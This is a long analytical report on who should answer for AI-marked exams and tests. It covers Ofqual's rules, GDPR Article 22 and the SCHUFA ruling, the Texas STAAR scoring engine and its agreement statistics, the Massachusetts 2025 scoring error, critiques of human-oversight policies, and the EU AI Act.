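The comparison with currency is harder to dismiss, because an employer who distrusts machine-marked grades will discount them no matter how much notice the pupils had. But this is a prediction about employers, and it could be wrong. Many universities already accept the Duolingo English Test, whose essay scores come from software. They may trust it for other reasons, or may not have thought about how it is marked, but machine marking has not made the certificate worthless.

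### How much the person has to do

Ofqual bars AI from being the "sole" marker, which leaves open how much a human marker must contribute. Williamson writes in one place that AI could not be the "sole or primary" marker under current rules. That wording would also exclude a system that proposes every mark for an examiner to confirm, but elsewhere she refers only to AI as the sole mechanism. She calls it "a key regulatory question" what type and degree of human involvement would be enough for accountability.

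One answer she cites, from legal scholarship, is that AI makes the decision if its output takes effect automatically, even if a person carries out the automatic step. An employee whose manager has told her to approve whatever the software proposes is part of that automatic process. By this test, a board has no human markers if its staff only click "accept", however many of them it employs.

*Using AI with confidence*, from the awarding organisation NCFE, allows assessors to use AI tools but requires them to review every submission in full and check the tools' output for errors, bias and fit with the mark scheme. Assessors remain fully accountable for the marks.

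The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the large exam boards, also lets teachers use AI to help them mark coursework, provided a person has final oversight. Amar Ujala's *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026), an Indian newspaper report relaying the Mail on Sunday, quotes a fierce critic of this guidance, the director of innovation at St Paul's Girls' School in London. He regards it as approval to put pupils' work into chatbots, with one small condition. He complains that the council neither restricts which tools teachers use nor requires any training, and that no evidence shows a mainstream chatbot can mark coursework. His school bans the practice. If he is right about how teachers will behave, a teacher could treat a glance at the AI's mark as "final oversight" without judging the pupil's work.

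### The European version: Article 22

European data protection law contains a more general form of this view. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The examples in the regulation's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A solely automated test result that kept someone from getting a university place would probably qualify too.

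An organisation may let software decide only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive information, such as health data.

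A company that sells an online language test might try to rely on its contract with the candidate to justify automated marking. It would then have to show that automated marking was necessary and not just cheaper, which is hard to show if a competitor uses human raters. Consent is also a doubtful basis, because the GDPR requires people to give it freely, and an applicant whose university insists on a certain test cannot easily refuse. National law would be a more secure basis for a public exam.

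Article 22 is weaker than Ofqual's rule in one important respect. Where an exception applies, software may decide first, and a person has to step in only if the candidate asks. Ofqual requires human judgement in the original mark for every candidate, including those who would never complain.

As with Ofqual's rule, much depends on the word "solely". The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent evasion in guidelines they finalised in 2018. They wrote that oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that whoever carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The employee who clicks "accept" would meet none of these requirements.

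### When a score is already a decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a defence similar to one that most testing companies would make, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). The companies would say that Article 22 does not apply to them because they only report scores and somebody else decides what to do with them.

A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, known as OQ, after receiving information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency to explain its score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application.

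The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the agency would not have to explain the score, having decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it without knowing how the agency had calculated it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so organisations must comply whether or not anyone invokes the right.

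Testing has the same gap. A university that requires 120 points on an English test may reject everyone below that score without reading the rest of their applications, and it cannot tell a rejected applicant why her essay scored badly. If the court's reasoning applies to testing, a company whose software alone produced the score would be making the decision under Article 22, even though it knows nothing about the course she applied for. The company would need to fit one of the exceptions and provide the safeguards. An employer that uses an aptitude test to reject half the applicants before a recruiter sees them looks like an even closer parallel.

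This extension calls for caution. The court ruled on credit agencies, contracts and the probability that someone will repay, whereas an English test reports how well a candidate performed on the day. Much would also depend on how the university used the score. An admissions tutor who considers it alongside school grades and an interview does not draw on it as strongly as a lender who refuses almost everyone with a low credit score. The same test score could therefore be a decision at one university and only information at another, and the company might not know which.

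The view that a person must make each consequential judgement fits the ruling better than it fits the article alone, because the ruling focuses on the point where the outcome is effectively settled. Having a person at the end of the process does not help if she only compares a number with a threshold.

### The United Kingdom's change of course

The SCHUFA ruling came after the United Kingdom had left the EU, so it does not bind British courts, although they may take it into account. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since loosened the UK's rules by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Most automated decisions no longer have to fall under one of the three exceptions. Organisations may let software take a significant decision as long as they tell the person about it and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Restrictions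 like the old ones remain for decisions based on sensitive data.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement", but it does not list what makes involvement meaningful. In deciding whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had already used meaningful involvement as a test in its guidance on AI under the old article. The regulator expects reviewers to play an active part, to weigh the system's recommendation alongside other relevant factors, and to have the authority and competence to go against it.

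An examiner who reads an essay and forms a view of it before looking at the software's suggestion would easily meet this description. An examiner who sees only the suggested mark and a confidence figure probably would not, because she has nothing to weigh the mark against.

Since the reform, data protection law would generally let an exam board in England have software mark an A-level essay by itself, with a person available afterwards for those who object, but Ofqual's conditions prevent this. Those conditions are stricter than the general law but also easier to remove, because Ofqual said in 2024 that it might add, remove or amend rules as the technology developed. They also apply only within Ofqual's remit, so a job applicant who takes an employer's online aptitude test is protected only by the general law.

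### The International Baccalaureate in 2020

In an early case of its kind, Norway's data protection authority tried to change exam grades. In 2020 the pandemic forced the International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs a diploma taught in schools around the world, to cancel its May exams. The IB instead calculated final grades from students' coursework, the grades their teachers had predicted and their schools' past results. Many students received lower grades than they had expected, and some lost university places.

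The Norwegian authority, Datatilsynet, applies the GDPR because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area. In August 2020 it sent the IB a preliminary notice that it intended to order the grades corrected. A student's grade depended partly on how earlier students at the same school had done, which was not evidence about her own work. Datatilsynet considered this unfair and the resulting grades inaccurate as statements about individuals. It based the notice on the GDPR's general requirements of fairness and accuracy, so it did not need to show that a machine had decided alone. Later that month, after protests in many countries, the IB issued revised results that raised some grades and lowered none.

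Examiners had marked the coursework that went into these grades, and teachers who knew the students had made the predictions. But a formula combined the marks and predictions, and nobody checked whether any individual student's grade fairly reflected what she could do. On this view, no person made the consequential judgement, which was the final grade.

The case also shows a weakness in Ofqual's distinction between AI and ordinary computing. Experts had designed the IB's formula in advance, and it could not adapt, so it was probably not AI under the 2024 definition. The same is probably true of Ofqual's own model for A levels that summer, which lowered nearly two-fifths of the grades that teachers in England had submitted. Ofqual abandoned it within days of the results. A rule that applied only to adaptive software would have covered neither system. The requirement that an assessor be a person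 making a judgement is a better safeguard because it applies whatever the technology.

### The cost of reading everything

If a person must read every essay properly, there may be little point in having software mark it. Say an examiner needs six minutes to read and mark an essay, and five to read it and check a mark the software has proposed. The board saves a minute of her time per essay, but it also has to pay for the software. It can save more time only by letting her skim, and then she is no longer making the judgement. Williamson accepts that it is difficult to build in human review without cancelling the efficiency gains. NCFE also concedes that its requirement to review work in full may reduce the time saved.

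One response is to have software check examiners' marks instead of suggesting them. An examiner and a program could each mark every essay, with the examiner seeing no suggestion, and a senior examiner would reread any essay where the two marks differed widely. The board would save nothing on the first marking, but each pupil would get a kind of second opinion that is too expensive to provide with people alone. Bauckham has suggested uses of this sort, such as detecting unexpected patterns in an examiner's marks, and Ofqual also sees promise in AI for training new markers. The second reading might correct a tired examiner's mistake, and if the program was wrong, the main harm would be an unnecessary reading.

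Full automation may also save less than it appears to, at least for national exams. Boards in England write new papers for each session and almost never trial the questions, so an engine that learns from marked answers would need examiners to mark a sample every summer before it could start. A general-purpose language model can avoid this step, which is a large part of its appeal, but it is also the least predictable kind of marker and the hardest to explain. Williamson also lists the loss of expertise among the risks of automation, a fear psychologists share. A board that stopped employing markers might eventually struggle to find anyone able to set the standard or hear an appeal.

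The objection to requiring human judgement still has force. Faster marking would help pupils who wait all summer for results, and cheaper marking might let boards set more essays and fewer short questions. If a commercial language test promises a score within days, having people mark every answer could raise the fee beyond what some applicants can pay. Insisting on human judgement places these burdens on candidates, which is easier to justify for an exam that a pupil takes once, after years of school, than for a test she can repeat next month.

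### The e-Assessment Association's reply

The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* represents people who would like to move faster on AI. The association's members include awarding organisations, researchers and companies that sell assessment technology, so some of them stand to gain. The association welcomed the July update and did not ask Ofqual to drop the sole-marker rule, but it wants regulation to develop along with the evidence and not act as a barrier. It regards human oversight as part of using AI responsibly, not as a reason to avoid AI.

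Its most persuasive point is that assessment has never relied on a single human judgement. Boards use double marking, moderation and statistical monitoring because examiners get tired and their standards drift. The fair comparison is therefore between the whole process with AI and the whole process without it, not between software and an ideal examiner. This is a good answer to anyone who opposes AI marking merely because it makes mistakes. It also exposes a weakness in precautionary reasoning, which tends to treat the existing arrangement as the safe one.

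When a moderator changes an examiner's mark, both of them have read the work and can say what they thought of it. Checks of this kind add further human judgements to the examiner's. They do not show that the examiner's judgement is dispensable, so they are a weak argument against the claim that a person should make it.

The association also cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91 per cent of the time, across tens of thousands of responses. The system referred responses to people when its confidence was low, and kept records so that anyone could examine a decision later. The figure is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing what counted as agreement, what kinds of question were asked and how often two examiners would have agreed on the same answers. Agreement of 91 per cent could be better than most examiners manage on essays, where several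 marks may be defensible, but it would be poor on one-word answers. Among 20,000 responses, up to 1,800 would differ from the benchmark. Williamson also stresses that agreement with human marks is not enough to establish validity.

Referring doubtful cases is an attractive compromise because it directs examiners' time to the answers where the software reports low confidence, but it works only if those are the answers the software is likely to mark wrongly. Williamson warns that the confidence levels current AI systems report are not always accurate, and that a model can report high confidence when it is wrong. The pupil with the rotten roots might be one of these cases. If the software had given her no mark and reported high confidence, no examiner would have seen her answer unless she complained or a routine check picked it out.

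## The testing organisation answers and people supervise the system

Some people in testing accept that an examiner may never read the pupil's answer about rotten roots, but they would still hold the exam board, or whichever organisation issued the result, accountable for her mark. The same would apply to every other score, including those produced by software alone. The organisation would meet this duty by testing the software before using it and supervising the marking as a whole. Bovens would recognise this as treating the organisation as a single actor.

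Several American states run their school tests this way, and Texas has described its methods in unusual detail. Since December 2023, software has given the first score to written answers on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which pupils take from third grade (about age eight) into high school. People then mark about a quarter of the answers. Jake Kobersky, a spokesman for the state's education agency, says the system "keeps human judgment at the center of scoring", according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026).

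### Human markers disagree too

Supporters of this view begin with the weaknesses of human marking. In *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the Texas Education Agency's evaluation of that year's reading tests, two trained readers gave the same mark to about 76 per cent of short answers worth two points. They agreed on an essay's mark for ideas, from 0 to 3, only 60 to 69 per cent of the time, varying by grade, so a pupil's mark depended partly on who read her essay.

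Testing organisations have long used training and rechecking to limit this. In Massachusetts, new scorers discuss sample answers and must then mark a qualifying set accurately, according to the state Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. Anyone who fails twice cannot mark that question. On this view, testing organisations should train, test and monitor a scoring engine as they would a human marker.

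Statistics can expose faults in human marking too. Education Week (2004) reported that in 2003, Connecticut officials saw that a new testing company's marks for written answers were much lower than in the company's trial the year before. People had marked all of these answers. State officials said the company agreed that the answers needed rescoring.

The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) heard a similar argument for software, that scoring engines had become at least as reliable as human scorers, worked quickly and applied the same algorithm to everyone. But this consistency means that a faulty engine can repeat its mistake on every similar answer in the state, whereas a tired examiner may mis-score an afternoon's scripts. A repeated mistake is also easier to find and correct, provided someone is checking for it.

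### From a training sample to a final mark

Cambium Assessment supplies the Texas engine and documented its own procedures in the 2024 evaluation, so the figures are a vendor's assessment of its own product. They cover 9.69 million answers to 24 questions, including eight essay questions.

People first mark answers from an earlier trial of each question. For an essay, two readers each give up to 3 points for ideas and up to 2 for conventions such as spelling and grammar, and the pupil's score is the sum of their marks. If the readers differ by more than one point on either, an expert decides. Cambium uses 70 per cent of the marked answers to build two scoring models for each question and 15 per cent for combining the models. It keeps the last 15 per cent for testing, because a model may do well on answers it has learned from and badly on new ones.

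During the live test, the engine scores every answer. It automatically gives some a zero, including blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", essays of eight words or fewer and essays that mostly copy the question or the reading passage. About a tenth of the 3.2 million essays received a zero this way, and no person had to read them. State officials set the limits beforehand, so these rules work much like the answer key to a multiple-choice test.

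The system then sends other answers to people. It picks about 10 per cent at random and adds answers that look unusual, for example because they contain many words that never appeared in the training sample. A separate statistical model estimates how likely the engine's mark is to match a person's, and the system sends people the tenth of answers with the lowest estimates. Readers do not see the engine's mark, so they cannot anchor on it, and their mark replaces it. In spring 2024, people gave the final score to 28.2 per cent of answers.

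Pupils' writing and markers' habits can change from year to year, a problem known as drift. Cambium therefore sent the state daily reports on how closely the engine and the readers agreed. A few days after the test closed, Cambium rebuilt the models with human marks from the random sample and used the rebuilt models to re-mark every answer.

This works well only if human readers mark enough essays in time. For the tenth-grade essay, Cambium had 2,515 usable essays and kept 376 of them to test a model that would re-mark about 458,000. The model's agreement with human marks was slightly lower across the full random sample of about 41,000 essays than in the small test, but still within the state's limits. Cambium suggested getting human marks back sooner in future.

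### What the agreement figures mean

The simplest check is exact agreement, the share of answers to which both markers give the same mark. But it treats a one-point gap the same as a five-point gap, so evaluators rely more on quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). They square the gap between the two marks for each answer and average the squares. Then they work out what that average would be if they shuffled one set of marks among the pupils at random.

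QWK = 1 − (average squared gap ÷ average squared gap after shuffling)

If the average squared gap is 0.5 and shuffling would raise it to 2.5, QWK is 0.8. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than with shuffled marks gives 0. Because the gaps are squared, one gap of three points counts as much as nine gaps of one point.

The standardised mean difference (SMD) shows whether software is harsher or more generous than people overall.

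SMD = (software's average mark − people's average mark) ÷ standard deviation of the marks

On the third-grade essay in Texas, the engine's average mark for conventions was 1.39 out of 4, and the readers' average was 1.54. The standard deviation, which measures how widely marks spread around their average, was about 1.43. Dividing the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation gives a standardised mean difference (SMD) of −0.10, so the engine gave slightly lower marks than the readers.

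Most of the limits Texas uses come from a 2012 paper by Williamson, Xi and Breyer (a different Williamson from the one who wrote Ofqual's working paper). QWK between software and people should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two people, and the SMD should be within 0.15 of zero. Texas added that exact agreement should be no more than 5.25 percentage points lower than between two people. ACT (2023), which runs a college admissions test in the United States, treats the 0.10 margin as the industry standard and found that 14 of its 165 combinations of essay question and scoring category did not meet it.

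Good engines now do about as well as a second human reader by these measures. *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, a guide for state education agencies by Lorié and Dadey (2026), puts the usual QWK between two people at 0.7 to 0.8 on common research tasks. It cites 0.78 and 0.83 for recent systems that use language models. In Texas, the engine's mark matched the readers' mark on 87 per cent of short answers in the random sample, while two readers agreed on 85 per cent. Software can match readers more often than readers match each other because a model built from many people's marks smooths out individual quirks.

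A scoring engine can have a high quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) and still make many small errors. On the Texas essays, QWK for ideas was between 0.86 and 0.92, yet the engine matched the readers' combined mark, out of 6, on only 49 to 59 per cent of essays. It was out by two points or more on 7 to 13 per cent. Two separate pairs of readers would often differ too, but Cambium had no figures on this.

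The SMD can be close to zero even when software marks weak essays too generously and strong ones too harshly, because the errors cancel out. OpRaise, a project led by Cambridge University, found this pattern when it had three recent language models mark 761 psychology essays from three British universities. According to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, the models usually took a few marks off an essay that lecturers had given 75 and added a few to one they had given 50, and they were least accurate around the boundaries between degree classes. An organisation can check for this pattern by comparing the spread of the software's marks with the spread of the human marks. The Texas engine, which learned from human marks on each question, did reasonably well on this comparison. On the sixth-grade essay, its marks for ideas had a standard deviation of 2.12, against 2.26 for the human readers.

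Texas also repeats the checks for boys and girls, three ethnic groups, poorer pupils and those still learning English. Every essay question met the limits for every group, but one short-answer question failed for boys and for English learners. If the engine had learned a bias against a group from the human readers, these comparisons would not reveal it, because both would mark that group too low.

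### How many errors get past the checks

The benefit of human re-marking depends on which answers people re-mark. Suppose software marks 100,000 essays and gets 10,000 of them wrong. Suppose also, for simplicity, that people re-mark a quarter of the essays and correct every error they see.

| How the system picks 25,000 essays | Errors people correct | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence estimates are no better than chance | 2,500 | 7,500 |
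| Essays with low confidence are twice as likely as average to be wrong | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The Texas short answers come close to the second assumption. People disagreed with the engine on about 13 per cent of the random sample and 27 per cent of the low-confidence answers, so the confidence estimates were useful but far from reliable. The low-confidence answers were also harder for people, who agreed with each other on 79 per cent of them, compared with the usual 85 per cent. Some of the engine's apparent errors may therefore be on answers with no clearly right mark.

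Texas also has people mark a random tenth. In the illustration, if 10,000 of the 25,000 essays people marked were chosen at random and the other 15,000 for low confidence, they would correct only about 4,000 errors, and 6,000 would remain. Replacing the random sample with more doubtful essays would correct more errors, but the organisation would then have no way to estimate how many remain among the essays nobody reads.

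### What happened when Texas schools asked for a second look

School districts in Texas can ask the state to have a person rescore a test. They have good reason to ask, because scores help determine each school's A-to-F rating, and years of failing grades can lead to a state takeover. KSAT reports that districts requested 2,758 reading rescores in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. More than 13,300 of the tests submitted in 2026, about a fifth, received higher scores.

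Rescoring changed the scores of fewer than 0.5 per cent of all written answers on the reading tests. State officials had defended the system the year before by stressing how small such shares were, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). This is a poor defence, because districts requested rescores for only about 2 per cent of tests, and the calculation treats every answer that nobody rechecked as correctly scored.

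But the fifth that rose is not a reliable measure of the engine's error rate. Districts choose tests whose marks look too low, and they choose carefully because the state charges them $50 for each one that does not improve. The state also never lowers a mark on review. Since two readers often disagree about an essay, a second reading under this rule will raise some marks even if the first ones were fair. People had given 42 per cent of the marks that later rose, although they mark little more than a quarter of all answers. This does not show that they are worse than the engine, because they get the hardest answers, but it suggests that a human reader would not have prevented all of these errors.

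The results for younger pupils are harder to explain away. In Dallas, 85 per cent of the machine-marked third-grade tests sent back for rescoring improved, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) gives figures for the Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City district, where rescoring changed 29 per cent of the tests from grades 3 to 8 but only 8 per cent of those from high-school English. Careful selection of tests and disagreement between readers might account for changes to one test in five, but hardly to 85 per cent.

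Texas has since begun to choose essays for re-marking by what is at stake as well as by the engine's confidence. Since December 2025, any pupil whose total is one point short of the next performance level has automatically had their essay re-marked by a person, at no cost to the district. State law requires this from 2027–28, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The addition is sensible because a one-point error matters much more to these pupils than to others. In 2026 the policy affected 23 per cent of the reading tests for grades 3 to 8 in the Northside district.

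In 2026, supervisors made a correction that did not involve the engine. Experts reviewed very short typed answers, such as a single word, that did not fit the scoring rules. They might, for example, accept "ferst" for "first". About 27,200 pupils gained credit, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). The review covered more than 1.6 million exams, and no school had to appeal.

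Kobersky says that marking every essay by hand would take four to five times as many scorers, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. The extra cost is about $5 or $6 for each of the 3.2 million pupils who took the reading tests. Avoiding it saves the state real money, but a parent might think it a small price for having a person read her child's essay. Speed may soon matter more, because the test that replaces STAAR in 2027–28 is meant to return results within two business days, according to Region 4 ESC's *February 2026 Accountability Updates* (2026), a briefing from a regional service centre for schools. Pupils will write their essays in the first half of April, which may leave time for people to mark some of them.

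### Other state and national tests

The share of marking done by people varies widely, even within one state. Around 2016, New Jersey had one person and one program mark each piece of writing, and a second person read it if the two scores were far apart. By 2025, software alone marked about 90 per cent of essays, Government Technology reports. Cambium took over the state's tests in 2026 and expects to send 25 per cent of answers to people.

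New Jersey officials stress that Cambium's engine is not generative AI. This is accurate but could mislead, because Cambium has used language models in scoring since 2020, according to Lorié and Dadey. They write that Cambium sets these models up to choose a score rather than write text, and that developers configure such engines to give identical answers the same mark. This addresses Ofqual's concern about marks changing between runs, but not its concern about explaining marks.

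ACT keeps a person involved in scoring each essay on its national admissions test. Its scoring engine has supplied one of the two scores on essays in the national digital test since December 2023, according to *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026). Massachusetts does the same for tenth-graders. For the state's essays in grades 3 to 8, software gives the first score and people mark only 10 per cent as a check.

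### The Massachusetts error of 2025

In mid-July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell, Massachusetts, compared pupils' essays with their preliminary scores and thought some scores were wrong. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, reread three essays. One score was out by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it 6.

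The district told the state's education department, whose contractor, Cognia, investigated and arranged for the affected essays to be rescored. About 1,400 of some 750,000 essays had received wrong scores, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The affected essays came from 145 districts, an average of nearly ten per district, though the article gives an average of one or two pupils.

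The department can fairly claim that its system corrected the error. It sends districts preliminary results so that they can report problems, and it had resolved this one by early August, before families normally receive full reports. Lowell did not have to pursue the contractor, and the department answered publicly for the mistake, though only after a television station had reported it. Its explanation was much weaker, because it attributed the wrong scores to a "technical issue", which gives parents no way to judge whether the error could happen again.

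The state should arguably have found the problem first through its own checks. The faulty scores were under 0.2 per cent of the total, too few to shift an average or QWK noticeably. But if people reread a random tenth of the essays, they would have seen about 140 of the faulty ones, and when a reader gives 6 to an essay with a score of 0, the gap is worth investigating. Perhaps nobody followed up individual gaps, or the fault arose after the second reading, when the scores were being transferred. It is unclear from the department's public explanation which of these happened.

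Connecticut's low marks in 2003 affected so many pupils that the error showed up in the averages. The Massachusetts scores were too rare to show up that way, but they were obviously wrong to anyone who read the essays. An organisation that relies on supervision needs to be able to catch both kinds of error. Teachers are well placed to notice the rare, obvious kind because they know how their pupils usually write, but they need to see the essays. The Texas Education Agency (2025) has let schools download pupils' written answers since spring 2026.

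### How few people are enough

Nobody has established how much human marking oversight requires. Crocker-Roberge suggested after the error that having people check 10 per cent might not be enough for high-stakes results. Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment, a non-profit consultancy, is comfortable with software marking about 80 per cent of writing. The president of New Jersey's largest teachers' union wants a person to recheck every failing score. In Ofqual's working paper, Williamson mentions, without endorsing it, an arrangement in which experts might only monitor the statistics.

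These percentages alone are a poor guide to the quality of oversight. If people reread a random tenth of all essays, they have an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one affected by a fault, even if the fault affects only 20 essays. Oversight then depends on whether anyone investigates the gap between the two marks and has the authority to hold back the results. A state that followed up every large gap in a 10 per cent sample could have better oversight than one that had people mark a quarter of the essays but looked only at the averages.

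Lorié and Dadey likewise define a human in the loop by their responsibility for the system rather than by their share of the work. They regard automated scoring as well supervised when experts choose the sample answers, mark enough of them to train the engine and check its output throughout. Language models may eventually need few or no marked answers for training, which would remove much of this human work. But programmes would still need people to mark real candidates' answers to check the software's accuracy.

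The number of answers people mark matters more than the percentage for detecting bias in the software. In Texas, a random tenth included almost 6,000 third-grade essays by English learners, enough to detect a slight bias against them. In an exam with 500 candidates, a tenth would be 50 essays, perhaps five of them by English learners. The exam board might have to mark nearly every essay by hand to learn whether the software was fair to them, and would then have little reason to use it.

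## The builders and buyers of the system answer for it

An exam board with 500 candidates may be unable to tell whether a marking engine is fair to its English learners. The company that sells the engine can pool results from all its customers and change the engine if the results are bad. An examiner who checks marks one at a time can do neither. People who hold the fourth view conclude that those who design, sell and commission a system should answer for its errors. Like the supporters of system-level oversight, they want an organisation to be accountable, but they include the exam board's suppliers. They also distrust arrangements that blame whoever looked at the result last.

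### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, a person who works with it can take the blame despite having had little control over what it did. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human. Elish allows that this may happen by accident.

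One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as it should have and then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and even a presidential commission that found problems throughout the plant wrote that the accident would have been minor except for human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But managers had put up with clogged filters for weeks and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves, and the designers had not given the operators a direct reading of the water level.

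She also discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver was at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The driver faced possible criminal charges when Elish wrote and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had given her a job that was mostly watching a car drive itself, which few people can do attentively for long.

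A reviewer of machine-marked essays can end up in a similar position. Suppose an exam board asks her to confirm 200 marks in an eight-hour day. She has 2.4 minutes for each essay, about half of what a careful check might take. She sees the essays one at a time, so she cannot tell that the engine deducts a mark from pupils who write short paragraphs. If her manager questions every mark she changes, she will soon change fewer. When a newspaper discovers the error, the board can name her as the person who approved every mark.

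The comparison with the operators at Three Mile Island is weaker for a psychologist in private practice because, unlike them, she chooses her own software and can set the report aside until she understands it. But the American states that hold such professionals responsible for AI while excusing the platforms have come close to writing the crumple zone into law.

### When oversight becomes an excuse

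Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that rules can assign blame to the reviewer before anything has gone wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and identified two flaws in the policies.

The first is that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies expect of them, a claim based on experiments with reviewers. Working conditions make it harder still. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to *Green*, a news item from Green's university (Hindi, 2025).

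The second flaw is that a policy with an ineffective safeguard makes it easier for a government to adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend. Officials can answer any complaint about the software's accuracy by saying that a person makes the final decision. If the decision turns out badly, the vendor and the agency's leaders can blame that person.

Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives should have done more before arresting anyone, but blaming them drew attention away from whether the department should have been using the software at all.

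Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. For example, an education department that wanted people to check machine-marked essays could give reviewers a batch with some deliberately wrong marks and publish the share they corrected. If they corrected only one in ten, the department could no longer cite the reviewers as its main safeguard.

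This proposal is demanding because the evidence would go out of date whenever the vendor changed the software or the department changed the reviewers' workload. Green's criticism also doesn't show that candidates would be better off without a reviewer. A reviewer who catches one error in ten still helps the candidates affected by those errors, and an employer no longer required to provide human review might stop reviewing decisions. His argument is strongest against using the reviewer to justify buying software that would be unacceptable without her.

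### Someone the candidate can reach

A pupil who thinks her mark is wrong can ask her school to contact the exam board. She will probably never learn which company built the marking engine, and the company would have little reason to reply if she wrote to it. People who want a named decision-maker can fairly object that a duty spread among engineers, managers and suppliers doesn't help her, and that reviewers who never have to justify their decisions have less reason to make them carefully.

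A customer who buys a faulty kettle can return it to the shop, even though the shop didn't make it and could not have seen the fault. The shop refunds her and then claims from the manufacturer. A psychologist or an exam board could answer to the candidate in the same way, as long as they could get an explanation and some money from the vendor afterwards.

Elish and Green object to blaming the reviewer for things she could not control, and a candidate can have a named contact without that happening. Bovens prefers to handle the problem of many hands by judging each person on their own contribution, which would also separate being the contact from taking the blame. The reviewer would have to show that she read the essay and applied the mark scheme, while the vendor and the board would answer for a pattern that nobody could see in a single essay.

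Vendors reasonably object that they cannot control how customers use their products. If a company has validated an English test for university admissions and an employer uses it to choose call-centre managers, the employer bears most of the responsibility for a bad choice. The law therefore has to divide the duties between builders and buyers.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's 2024 AI Act divides responsibility for an AI system between its provider and its deployer. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, calls them the developer and the user. The provider is normally the vendor, and the deployer is the exam board, university or employer that uses the system. A company outside the EU can still be a provider if it sells its system there, so the Act could apply to an American test developer.

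The Act's main duties apply to uses it lists as high-risk. In education, these are deciding whom to admit to an institution, evaluating what people have learned, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. In employment, they include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The lists cover most stages of a test, but not question writing itself. Separate rules on medical devices may cover diagnostic software for patients.

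Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI system in these sectors is high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment or check one already made, but not systems that profile people. Its preamble gives the example of software that compares a teacher's grades with her usual pattern and flags inconsistencies. Bauckham's suggestion that AI could detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marks is very similar.

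| Subject | Provider, usually the vendor | Deployer, such as an exam board or employer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Manage risks, use suitable training data and test the system's accuracy | Follow the instructions and supply suitable data |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Choose overseers with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Logging | Build in automatic records of what the system does | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
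| Faults | Correct them and report serious incidents | Stop using a system that presents a risk, and tell the provider and the authorities |
| Information | Give deployers instructions that cover the system's limits | Tell candidates that it is using the system to help make decisions about them |

Education and employment vendors can assess their own compliance without an outside examiner. This weakens a law meant to hold them to account, although an authority can ask for their documentation later.

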